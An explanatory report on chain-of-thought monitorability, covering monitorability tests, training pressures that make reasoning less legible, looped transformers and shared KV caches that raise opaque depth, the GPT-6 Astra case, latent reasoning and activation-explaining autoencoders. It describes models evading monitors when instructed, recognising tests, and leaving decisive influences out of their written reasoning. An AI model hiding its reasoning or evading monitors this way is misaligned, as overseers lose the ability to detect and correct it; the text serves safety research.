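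Testers estimate R from a limited number of responses, so chance can exaggerate a hint's effect. They keep only the questions where the hint appears to make a difference, and some of these will have passed because of that exaggeration. Scoring the questions on the same responses would overstate how often the hint mattered and make the monitor look worse than it is. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore follows Guan and colleagues in using one batch of responses to choose the questions and a fresh batch to score them.

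*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that longer chains of thought are generally more monitorable. A new architecture might therefore score worse on monitorability just because its chains are shorter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* tests Beam and a comparison model at three levels of reasoning effort each, so that readers can compare them at similar lengths.

The tests also differ in how well they distinguish between models. When Van Deventer and colleagues ran six of them on twelve models, scores clustered near the top on the physics test and on one about personal advice, and near the bottom on a test of moral judgement. A developer who changed an architecture and saw no change in scores on tests like these would learn little, because a moderate loss of monitorability might not affect the scores.

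Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, proposed a less demanding method, in which a language model grades each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the text, which must be in the language of the prompt. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer. A complete proof in code would score 0 for legibility but could score 4 for coverage, while a page of dots would score 0 for coverage.

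They graded only correct answers to hard problems, so that a model's confusion wouldn't count as opacity. To check the grader, they damaged good chains of thought. Encoding the text lowered the legibility score, and deleting the most important step lowered the coverage score. Five reasoning models from 2025 scored 97 to 100 per cent on legibility and 95 to 99 per cent on coverage. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes switched to Chinese, and some of its chains left out most of the calculations the answer required.

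These scores are a reasonable early warning. If a new model's coverage fell to 60 per cent, something would clearly have changed. But coverage measures whether a reader could get from the text to the answer, and a model can write sound reasoning for an answer without mentioning something else that influenced it. Emmons and colleagues present their measure as a complement to tests against models that try to evade monitoring.

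Bürger and colleagues found influences of this kind when models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families did a difficult medical task, choosing among many diagnoses. They looked at correct answers that the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving without a chain of thought, so the text couldn't be a justification for an answer it had already found. The patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of these answers and another clinical attribute at least 24 per cent, but the reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

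Bürger and colleagues' explanation is that a model may need to write for one part of a task and not for another. For example, it might need written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units but be able to account for the patient's age within a single forward pass. Age could also slightly influence many of the written steps without being the subject of any of them. They expect monitoring to become reliable only when a model must spend many consecutive forward passes mainly on what the monitor is meant to detect. Their experiments don't test that prediction.

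### How training changes what a model writes

Developers can also lose readable reasoning by changing only how they train a model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that text will mean what it appears to mean if training directly optimised the model to imitate human writing or to look good to people, and if other incentives on the text are weak. Reinforcement learning for reasoning adds a competing incentive, because it rewards whatever text leads to the right answer. They think reinforcement learning has so far shaped the chain of thought less than pretraining has, but that this may change if developers scale it up significantly.

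Korbak and colleagues also worry that reinforcement learning that scores only outcomes could make a model's reasoning harder to read, since it doesn't reward legibility. They cite earlier research in which language models drifted away from readable English under such training. Scoring the reasoning directly, for instance to keep it polite, may instead teach the model to leave out things that would look bad.

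Training can also affect the written reasoning indirectly, for example when the effects of training on answers spill over into it. Van Deventer and colleagues cite *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori and colleagues, 2025) as part of their evidence that training choices can make the reasoning less informative. If human raters see the reasoning, it may affect how they rate the answer, and later training will then pass their preferences on to the model. Korbak and colleagues describe a slower route, in which developers use a monitor to find flaws that models exploit during training and fix each one it finds. The remaining flaws will tend to be those that models exploit without revealing it in their reasoning, and over several generations of models this could favour uninformative reasoning.

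Rewarding models for shorter reasoning has had mixed effects on monitorability. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measured monitorability as the monitor's success rate on influenced answers multiplied by its success rate on uninfluenced ones. On a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, shortening chains of thought by up to 70 per cent lowered this score by no more than 0.08. The score fell further with other cues. When a shortened version of Qwen3-8B's reasoning led to the answer that a cue suggested, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for the original model. The shorter text still mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached independently. Monitorability depended more on how much a chain had shrunk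 relative to the original model's than on its absolute length.

Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview shows how hard these pressures are to exclude. The company avoids training against monitors that read the chain of thought, but a technical error exposed the reasoning to the scoring code in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. Whether an episode was affected depended mostly on its environment. The faulty environments covered computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Early in its training, Mythos Preview also imitated transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. This chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

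Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how the model reasons. It found that replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase didn't reduce its performance on mathematics problems. This suggests that the words had their ordinary meaning there, but a paraphrase test can't detect anything the model left out.

Korbak and colleagues do not rule out supervising reasoning, which might make models reason more safely or help with tasks whose results are hard to judge. They think a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a large improvement in alignment.

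## Looped transformers and GPT-6 Astra

A looped transformer runs some of its layers more than once before it produces a token, which makes the model deeper without adding weights. This design is also called recurrent depth. The idea goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018. It became publicly controversial in September 2026, when a news report linked it to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### The recurrent-depth model

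Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn, the first recurrent-depth language model of its scale, and described it in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. They thought it wasteful that a model must reduce compute-heavy internal reasoning to one written token at a time. They also hoped looping would capture kinds of thinking that are hard to put into words, such as physical intuition.

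Huginn has eight layers in three groups. Two entry layers (P) turn the input tokens, x, into vectors, e. Four core layers (R) then run r times, revising a state, s, that holds one vector for each position in the text. Two exit layers (C) turn the final state into probabilities, p, for the next token:

e = P(x)

s₀ = random numbers

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

p = C(s_r)

On every pass, the core layers receive their previous output and the original input. Geiping and colleagues compare this with gradient descent, which improves a guess through repeated small corrections and must use the data for each one. The random starting state encourages the model to reach the same final state whatever state it starts from. When the core runs 32 times (r = 32), a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores weights for only eight.

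During training, the program drew a new r at random for each small batch of text. The average was 32, with most draws lower and a few much higher, so the model had to learn to give a usable answer after many different numbers of passes. To save memory, the program traced errors back through only the last eight passes. Anyone running the finished model can choose r or let the software stop once two successive passes give nearly the same probabilities. Under that stopping rule, Huginn took about 3.5 more passes on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics.

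A looped architecture makes extra depth available, but whether the model uses it depends on training. Geiping and colleagues needed three attempts to train a model that used its loops. In the first, the vectors at all positions became nearly identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous pass, and its predictions were no better after 32 passes than after one. They fixed this by changing the normalisation steps and using a much lower learning rate.

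The final Huginn model has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 800 billion tokens, a large share of them code and mathematics. On SciQ, a set of science questions that mostly require recall, its accuracy was 47 per cent with one pass, 85 per cent with four and 94 per cent with 16, with no further gain at 32. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored zero with one pass and 42 per cent with 32, under the more lenient of two marking schemes. The GSM8K prompts included worked examples, so the loops added to written reasoning rather than replacing it. Huginn also benefited from more passes when the prompt contained more examples. On a set of harder science questions, its accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 passes with no examples, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 or more examples.

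Geiping and colleagues tested how much of this came from looping by training a second model on the same data but running its core layers only once. After 180 billion tokens, the looped model scored 10 per cent on GSM8K and the other model scored 2 per cent. The relative gap was smaller on SciQ, where they scored 81 and 73 per cent. But the looped model did far more computation per token, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of looping from that of extra computation.

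Researchers plotted how the state at each position in a looped transformer changed from pass to pass. For many tokens, the state settled down. For others, it followed a regular orbit, as with the "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette. Occasionally it drifted steadily in one direction, which the model might use to count its passes. The states settled most slowly on the key words of a question. The plots show the shape of the calculation, and the explanations for these patterns are guesses. Someone looking at an orbit can tell that the model is working on a number, but not what result it is reaching.

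But they also found that Huginn's state followed similar paths from different random starting points, so an investigator who reruns a transcript should be able to recover roughly the same activations without knowing the original random numbers.

### Later models and the cost of looping

Developers have since built looped models that people can download and use. Raschka, in a 2026 article on Astra and looped transformers, describes several of them:

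- Ouro, from ByteDance (2025), comes in a 2.6-billion-parameter version that runs 48 layers four times, for 192 in all. A learned gate can choose which pass supplies the answer, though the released code computes all four regardless.
- Mixture-of-Recursions (2025) uses a small learned router to decide how many passes each token receives. An ordinary transformer did better at the smallest size tested. At larger sizes the looped version often won when the training budget was small, and the two were close when it was large.
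- Nanbeige4.2-3B (July 2026) runs its 22 layers twice. Its developers found that a third pass helped a little, but it slowed training and made it less stable.

Looping mainly saves memory for weights. Nanbeige's layers take up about half the space of 44 separate ones. Raschka points out that looping saves no computation, since each token still goes through 44 layers, and that training has to trace errors back through both passes. The key–value cache doesn't shrink either, because each layer receives different vectors on the second pass and produces new keys and values that the model must store separately.

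New layers also give a model room for additional knowledge and ways of processing it, while looping only reapplies what the existing layers contain, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that discussed the Astra case in detail. The blog compares looping to giving a mathematician more time, and adding layers to finding a better-trained one. Huginn's results fit this description. It scored 38 per cent on a set of elementary science questions, 8 points behind the best ordinary model of similar size. When the prompt included a relevant fact, Huginn scored 49 per cent and the gap narrowed to about 4 points.

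### What looping does to opaque depth

Raschka, in *looped depth sharing*, gives a simple way to count the layers that a token goes through:

layer applications = layers before the loop + (layers in the loop × passes) + layers after the loop

The 60-layer model from the earlier example has an opaque serial depth of 5,160, or 86 per layer. If it ran all its layers twice, each token would go through 120 layers, and the depth would be about 120 × 86 = 10,320. If it ran only the middle 40 layers twice, each token would go through 10 + 80 + 10 = 100 layers, and the depth would be about 8,600. Real models may need a few more steps where one pass joins the next.

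These figures assume that each pass keeps its own keys and values. The first pass at a new token then reads only what the first pass stored at earlier tokens, and the second pass reads only what the second pass stored. Information from a later pass can reach an earlier one only through a written token, so the limit stays near 10,320 however many tokens the model writes.

The bound on depth disappears if later passes overwrite the cache entries of earlier ones, as MBaert (2026) explains in the LessWrong post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*. Geiping and colleagues had used this method to save memory, giving Huginn a fixed number of cache slots for each token. Suppose a model makes ten passes per token and has five slots. The sixth pass overwrites what the first pass stored, so the first pass at the next token reads the sixth pass's result. The model can carry this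 result through five more passes, store it in the same slot, and pick it up again at the token after that.

Each new token can then add five passes to a chain of calculation that nobody can read. In the 60-layer example, with two passes and one shared set of slots, each token adds 60 layers. After 1,000 tokens, the opaque depth would be about 5.2 million. The model would still have to write, because it needs new positions to continue the calculation, but the words could be filler. Korbak and colleagues' argument that long reasoning has to pass through the text therefore no longer holds.

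If later passes only reuse what the first pass stored, no information flows from later passes back to earlier ones, and depth stays bounded. There are also reasons to doubt that models will easily learn to exploit sharing that does let information flow back. Huginn was trained without shared cache slots, which Geiping and colleagues introduced only when running the finished model. Standard training processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, one pass at a time, so the first pass at one token can't use the results of the sixth pass at the token before. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing the cache between passes but went back to separate caches because the model performed worse.

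But researchers are looking for other ways to get this kind of depth. To raise effective depth, *The Recurrent Transformer* (Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues, 2026) changes which keys and values a layer reads. A rule that limited only the number of loops might not cover a design like this.

### The Astra case

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information reported that OpenAI had built the model with recurrent depth. Hashim says the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the computation graphs of the company's current models, including Astra, had a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that Astra used loops. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to the post.

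Kahn (2026) adds in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later. Pachocki also expected monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". According to Kahn, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. This nearly confirms the report, but it is Kahn's paraphrase. Raschka, writing about a week after the release, considered looping highly likely but still unconfirmed. He noted that Pachocki's figure would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

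OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) confirms that Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than those of earlier models, as measured by tests that Guan and colleagues developed. Most of the decrease came from shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence a monitor needed. When OpenAI compared Astra with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on chains of similar length, the difference mostly disappeared for longer chains, but Astra remained less monitorable in a few tests. A monitor that could see only the model's actions did better on Astra than on Sol, while one that could see everything generally did worse.

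Astra was also better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and could sometimes avoid detection when testers instructed it to. OpenAI found no sign that it could hide the reasoning needed for a task inside unrelated text. This suggests that having to write out long reasoning still protects against misbehaviour that depends on it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. However, weaker monitoring makes this improvement harder to verify.

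On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". One reason he gave was that models now mix reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, which makes it harder to keep training pressure off the reasoning. He also wrote that models have become better at managing their own reasoning and that better pretraining has made them much more capable without any written reasoning, but he didn't mention architecture.

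Outside tests also found a large rise in what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. The system card cites work by UK AISI suggesting that its no-CoT time horizon may have grown about tenfold. In an independent test quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if Fable 5.1 solved half of a set of tasks, Astra would solve about 90 per cent, and if Fable 5.1 solved a tenth, Astra would solve about half.

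MBaert ran a test meant to measure serial reasoning. Each model read a long list of small calculations on four variables, each using earlier results, and had to give the final number immediately. At a 50 per cent success rate, Astra handled lists about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could, and seven times as long as GPT-4. MBaert then noticed that Astra could predict the answers to some simple lists statistically, without doing every step. On new versions designed to prevent this, every model did worse, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

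In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that chain-of-thought monitoring was weaker for this model than for GPT-6 Astra in some tests. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz concludes that monitoring the chain of thought has lost, or will soon lose, most of its value where it matters, although he accepts that monitors can still catch some attempts at sabotage when they also see the model's actions. His conclusion about lost value goes further than the published tests, since a monitor can get weaker in some tests and still catch a good deal.

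### Are loops worse than ordinary layers?

According to Astral Codex Ten, the best argument for Pachocki's position is that looping layers is no worse for oversight than adding the same number of ordinary layers. A model that runs its 90 layers twice can do at most 180 layers of work before it writes something, the same as a model with 180 separate layers, so the two have about the same opaque serial depth. Developers have added layers for years without much protest. The primer *Looped Transformers* cites some experimental support from a 2025 study by Saunshi and colleagues, in which a block of layers run several times could perform like an ordinary transformer of the same total depth on reasoning tasks.

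The rate of growth also supports Pachocki's position. At the pace Sheffield and colleagues estimated for ordinary scaling, depth would have doubled in the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra. If Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, it is roughly what it might have been without loops.

The opposing worry is mainly about what developers do next. Sheffield and colleagues found that in ordinary models, extra depth has come with a much larger increase in parameters. Looping the whole model lets a developer double its depth without adding parameters, at roughly twice the computation per token. Several experts Kahn interviewed were less concerned about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further.

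Depth can also change after training. Huginn was trained with an average of 32 passes, but Geiping and colleagues got their best GSM8K score, 47 per cent, by running an averaged version of its weights with 64. Whoever runs such a model can raise its opaque depth by changing one number. Tests at 32 passes would then be weak evidence of what the same weights could do at 64, so an auditor would need to know the highest setting anyone could use.

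Computation is the main limit on how many passes developers use. Training Huginn with 32 passes took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters, about nine times Huginn's size. Astral Codex Ten points out that each extra pass also leaves less of a fixed computation budget for writing tokens, so at some point a developer does better by letting the model write more. The gains from looping also tend to level off, and Nanbeige's developers stopped at two passes. The blog adds that nobody has yet managed to train a model to loop until it solves a problem, because models learn much of their step-by-step reasoning from human text.

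A loop with separate caches is therefore about as opaque as the equivalent stack of layers, and the case against it rests on how easily developers could add more loops. That case is reasonable, but it depends on future gains from looping that nobody has measured at Astra's scale. A loop with a shared cache is different because the equivalent stack of ordinary layers would have to grow with every token. We can't tell from Pachocki's statement which type Astra has, if it has either. As MBaert notes, he didn't say whether he was measuring depth for one token or for a whole answer, and OpenAI hasn't described the cache. One reader replied to MBaert that OpenAI's statements would be close to lies if Astra did share the cache in this way, which is a fair reason to think it doesn't, though not technical evidence.

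### Why looping can't yet be separated from training

Critics tend to link Astra's ability to reason without writing to its loops, while OpenAI tends to link it to better pretraining. Both explanations are plausible. Before Astra, larger models did more in a single pass than smaller ones, and Xu and colleagues found that extra layers made no difference to a small model that hadn't learned to use them. But Huginn could do almost no mathematics without looping.

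The public figures aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right. In MBaert's first test, Astra had a sevenfold advantage over GPT-4, though by Pachocki's count it has at most twice the depth. Depth alone would be a poor explanation for a gap that large. Better training could have taught Astra to use its layers more efficiently or to do more steps in parallel. A shared cache could also produce such a gap, because the calculations in the test follow one another in the text, but MBaert doesn't claim that the results prove this explanation.

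In Astra's system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain why the model controls its written reasoning better. This control increased particularly during reinforcement learning, which points to training. OpenAI makes no such claim about Astra's ability to work without a chain of thought or about its shorter chains, which account for most of the loss of monitorability. It also found that better control correlated with a greater ability to work without a chain of thought, and doesn't yet know why. The card's training section doesn't describe the architecture.

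To isolate the effect of looping, researchers would need two models of similar size, one with loops and one without, trained on the same data with the same amount of compute. They would then give both the same reinforcement learning and compare their monitorability at equal lengths of reasoning. An easier test would be to run Astra with fewer passes and see how much of its silent reasoning remained, although a model that always trained with two passes might fail with one for unrelated reasons. OpenAI could run either test, and could publish the number of passes and the layout of the cache without releasing the weights. Outsiders can only compare Astra with models that also differ from it in size, data and training.

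## Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A looped transformer that keeps a separate cache for each pass still has to output a word before its first layer can use what its last layer has computed. Some designs remove this requirement by feeding the last layer's vector back into the first layer as the next input, so the model can reason for many steps without producing words. Researchers call this latent reasoning, or informally neuralese.

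### Coconut

The best-known version is Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) at Meta presented in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. They argued that a model uses almost the same amount of computation for each word in a chain of thought, even though most words only keep the text fluent and a few require difficult planning.

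Coconut has two modes. In language mode it works like any other language model. In latent mode it skips the choice of a token:

ordinary step: input(t+1) = embedding of the token chosen from h(t)

latent step: input(t+1) = h(t)

Here h(t) is the final hidden state, the vector that the top layer computes at position t. An embedding is the vector that the model looks up for a token. Markers in the text start and end latent mode.

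Nobody has example vectors for a model to imitate, so Hao and colleagues began with written solutions and replaced them in stages. Suppose a solution has three steps. The model first learns to write all three and the answer. Two vectors then replace the first step, and the model learns to write the other two steps and the answer. Next, four vectors replace the first two steps, and in the last stage vectors replace all three, so the model writes only the answer. Training scores only the remaining text, so a vector doesn't have to preserve the content of the step it replaced, as long as it helps the model predict the text that follows.

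Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the GSM8K school mathematics problems and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they designed. A ProsQA puzzle lists invented facts, such as "every grimpus is a rorpus", and the model has to find the chain of facts that connects a name to a category. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 77.5 |
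| Answer only, no reasoning | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Same stages, fixed pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Same stages, nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |

On GSM8K, the vectors gave the model about two thirds of the benefit of written reasoning, and it generated about 8 tokens per problem instead of 25. The last two rows show that the vectors had little to do with the stronger result on ProsQA, where gradually removing the written steps during training was enough. An earlier method called iCoT, which also removes the written steps gradually but puts nothing in their place, scored 98.2 on ProsQA and 30.0 on GSM8K. A change in training alone therefore beat the new architecture on ProsQA and came within about four points of it on GSM8K.

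Hao and colleagues also proposed that a vector can hold several possible next steps at once, so the model can search many branches of a puzzle instead of committing to one. To test this, they ended latent mode early and measured the probabilities of the model's possible next words. In one puzzle, the most likely option after one vector had a probability of 0.33. After two vectors, an option on a different branch had a probability of 0.87, so the first vector had evidently left several branches open. But a spread of probabilities can also reflect ordinary uncertainty, and the high scores without vectors suggest that these puzzles don't require this kind of search.

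### Newer designs

The full-bandwidth transformer keeps the words and adds the vectors alongside them. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine the token that the model has just chosen with the top layer's vector from the previous position:

input(t) = (W_H · h(t−1)) ⊙ σ(W_G · e(t))

Here e(t) is the embedding of the chosen token, and W_H and W_G are matrices of learned weights. The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The vector from the top layer supplies the content, and the token scales each part of it. This adds less than 1 per cent to the computation for each token.

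Wang and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. After training to follow instructions, one of the 400-billion-token models scored 71.0 per cent on GSM8K with the feedback on and 67.9 per cent with it off. Ordinary transformers scored 68.4 per cent after 400 billion tokens and 70.1 per cent after a trillion. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the feedback model scored 47.2 per cent, compared with 44.9 per cent for the ordinary transformer trained on 400 billion tokens and 50.0 per cent for the one trained on a trillion. The gains are modest, and the feedback model used 28 per cent more training computation than an ordinary model on the same text.

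Before instruction training, the feedback often made the model's written reasoning shorter. The effect was weaker once the model had been trained to imitate worked examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that those examples of ordinary written reasoning taught the model to spell everything out again. Training the model further on its own reasoning might keep that reasoning short, but they haven't tested this.

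Another approach passes a mixture of words, often called a soft token, to the next step. If the model gives "left" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "left" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "right". This lets the model carry both possibilities forward. The simplest version works with an existing model and no new training. A reader can still list the candidate words and their weights. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count these mixtures as readable, while Sheffield and colleagues count them as opaque.

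Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, gave existing models 64 new tokens with no prior meaning. In their method, abstract chain of thought, the model produces up to 128 of these tokens and then answers in ordinary language. During training, the model can use a written solution when processing the new tokens, but it can use only the question and those tokens when answering. Any useful information from the written solution therefore has to reach the answer through the new tokens. The model then learns to produce the tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of this training, reinforcement learning rewards token sequences that lead to good answers.

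With this method, Qwen3-8B scored 90.8 per cent on MATH-500 using an average of 144 tokens, including the answer. A version that learned to reason in words, also with reinforcement learning, scored 92.6 per cent but used 1,671 tokens, 11.6 times as many. Shuffling the invented tokens lowered accuracy by about 8 points, so their order mattered. However, a model trained only on questions and reference answers, without chains of thought, reached 85.8 per cent, so the invented tokens and the reinforcement learning together account for only about five points.

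The saving was smaller on AIME 2025, a harder mathematics competition. The model scored 24.4 per cent using 3,438 tokens, compared with 25.6 per cent using 9,343 tokens for written reasoning. It could use at most 128 invented tokens, so more than 3,300 were ordinary ones. The model apparently still did much of its reasoning in text on these problems, the hardest tested.

### How much can pass unread

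A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6, bits. In the model that Wang and colleagues built, the vector has 1,536 numbers. At 16 bits per number, it can hold 24,576 bits, nearly 1,500 times as much as the token. In the 60-layer model from the earlier examples, the vector has 8,192 numbers, and the ratio is nearly 8,000. No model could use all of this capacity, because later layers treat many slightly different vectors as the same, but even 1 per cent of it would be far more than a token can carry.

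Reasoning can pass through a narrow channel and still be unreadable to people. A token from a vocabulary of 64 invented tokens carries at most 6 bits, so a full sequence of 128 carries at most 768, about as much as 46 ordinary tokens. But people don't know what the invented tokens mean. Sheffield and colleagues consider an alternative rule that would count any sufficiently narrow channel as readable. They see a drawback in this rule because it would rate invented tokens as highly as English.

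Latent reasoning also increases opaque serial depth. In the 60-layer model, 1,000 latent steps in a row raise it from 5,160 to about 5.2 million, because each pass starts from the result of the last. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the general bounds, on the assumption that nobody can interpret the latent steps:

standard transformer: O( L × (log T + log D) )

latent chain of thought: O( L × N × (log T + log D) )

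L is the number of layers, T the length of the text, D the width of the vectors and N the number of latent steps. O(…) means that depth grows at most in proportion to the expression in brackets. Longer reasoning barely changes the bound for a standard transformer, because T appears only inside a logarithm, but doubling the number of latent steps doubles the bound for a latent transformer.

A full-bandwidth transformer has the same problem even though it writes a word at every step, because the vectors form a second path that bypasses the words. Wang and colleagues say that their feedback adds no asymptotic depth, but they mean the total depth of generating a text, which was already proportional to the text's length. With the feedback, that whole calculation can be one opaque stretch, instead of the short opaque stretches between written tokens in an ordinary transformer.

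One of their experiments suggests that their own model makes little use of this. They wanted to rebuild the key-value cache from a stored transcript, which is harder than in an ordinary transformer because each input depended on an unsaved vector. Replaying the transcript token by token recovers the vectors but is slow, so they processed all the tokens in parallel and repeated this several times, each time feeding in the vectors from the previous run. After three runs, the keys and values were within about 1.2 per cent of the originals, and the model's top choice for the next token matched at 99.9 per cent of positions. Most of the remaining error came from rounding.

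This would help anyone investigating an incident, who could recover the model's activations from the transcript and the weights. It also suggests that the model's opaque reasoning spans a few forward passes rather than hundreds. With three runs, a vector can reflect at most two earlier rounds of feedback, so three runs shouldn't have been enough to reproduce a long calculation carried from vector to vector. However, the test covered only four mathematics transcripts, and training had used at most three passes, so the model had little chance to learn longer calculations. Reinforcement learning with the feedback on might teach it to perform them.

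### What has held latent reasoning back

Training is the most obvious obstacle to reasoning in vectors. An ordinary transformer can learn from every position in a text at once because the correct words are already there. A model that reasons in latent vectors has to compute them in order, since each depends on the one before. With six latent steps, Coconut needs seven consecutive forward passes for each training example.

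Wang and colleagues reduce the computation this training requires by doing 75 per cent of it in the usual way and adding extra passes only near the end. Each extra pass works on all positions in parallel, using vectors from the pass before. When they trained with no more than two passes, the model became unstable once the feedback ran for longer than it had in training. Using three passes in 3 per cent of training batches fixed this. They don't know exactly why so few passes are enough.

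Latent feedback also makes reinforcement learning harder. Developers often train on transcripts produced by a slightly different version of the model, and they need to know how likely the current version would be to produce the same text. An ordinary transformer can compute this in one parallel pass. With latent feedback, developers must either replay each transcript one token at a time or approximate the result. Wang and colleagues propose approximations but haven't yet used them to train a model.

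Latent reasoning also loses most of the advantage that models get from human writing. Pretraining supplies a vast number of written explanations, but no comparable collection of useful vectors exists. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that Coconut needs its training stages because supervising the latent states directly isn't feasible. Without the stages, Coconut did slightly worse on GSM8K than a model that didn't reason at all. Invented tokens didn't help either when Ramji and colleagues used reinforcement learning alone. Their model scored 82.0 per cent on MATH-500, no better than the 82.4 per cent it started from. So far, both methods have depended on written reasoning for training.

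Words may have advantages for exact work. Choosing a token commits the model to one path. According to *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, this commitment allows precise computation but risks early mistakes. If a model writes "17", the next step starts from exactly 17, whereas a vector can drift a little with every step.

Finally, developers lose a debugging tool when a model reasons in vectors. An engineer can often find the faulty line in written reasoning, but with a chain of vectors has only the wrong answer to work from. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the business value of readable reasoning as one reason companies might not switch. It also suggests that natural language may be a strong local optimum, meaning a model that already reasons well in words would get worse before it got better at reasoning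 in another form.

Another post, *What is neuralese?*, describes current designs as an obvious step towards full latent reasoning and says companies are unlikely to stop there without regulation or resistance from their own staff. Training and debugging costs are reasons to stop, but they aren't permanent. For example, a developer can now add latent feedback late in an ordinary training run with 28 per cent more computation, at least in a small model.

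### Translating vectors back into words

Losing the words would matter less if people could recover them from the vectors. The simplest method, called the logit lens, applies the model's usual output step to a vector and lists the words the model would most likely have produced from it. Hao and colleagues tried this on a Coconut model solving a mathematics problem and found that the first vector often corresponded to intermediate results of the calculation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention the logit lens as a reason latent steps might be readable, but leave the question open.

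That success may be partly due to Coconut's training, in which a small model solved short problems and vectors replaced steps that people had written. A model that developed its own methods through reinforcement learning might have intermediate results with no common name. A list of likely words would then be a poor summary of a vector with thousands of numbers.

Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, can produce fuller descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two language models. The verbaliser writes a description of a vector from inside the model under study, and the reconstructor tries to recreate the vector from that description. Reinforcement learning trains the two together to make the recreated vector as close to the original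 as possible, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions.

The training goal was reconstruction, but the descriptions also read as plausible accounts of what the model was representing. By the researchers' own measurements, they became more informative as training went on. Anthropic has used NLAs to audit its models before release. Dubach (2026) critiques their use in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and in studying whether Claude recognises when it is being tested. Dubach accepts that the method works but argues that Anthropic's press release omits structural problems with it.

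A false description can still produce a good reconstruction. The verbaliser and reconstructor might develop a private code in which "the user seems impatient" means that the answer is 7. The reconstructor would then recover the vector correctly, but the description would mislead a reader. Probably more often, the verbaliser would correctly report that the text is about a bank transfer but add a wrong guess about the model's intention. If the topic accounts for most of the numbers in the vector, the reconstruction will still be close, and training will hardly penalise the guess. Reconstruction may therefore be weakest at checking claims about intentions, which are the claims overseers most want to check.

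Researchers can test for both failures. If a paraphrase of the description works as well as the original, the description is less likely to contain a private code. Researchers can also change one claim in the description and see whether the reconstructed vector changes, or examine a model in which they have planted a known fact or goal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard coherent text as only a sanity check.

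Sheffield and colleagues use NLAs to show how a system could appear to reason in words without doing so. A developer could translate the top layer's vector into a long block of text, translate the text back into a vector, and feed that into the next step, so that every step passed through English sentences. But if the text allowed a nearly perfect reconstruction of the vector, the system would behave as if it passed the vectors on directly, and the developer could remove the translation to save time. They therefore count such a system as opaque. They also think text optimised to reproduce a model's internal state could easily lose its ordinary meaning.

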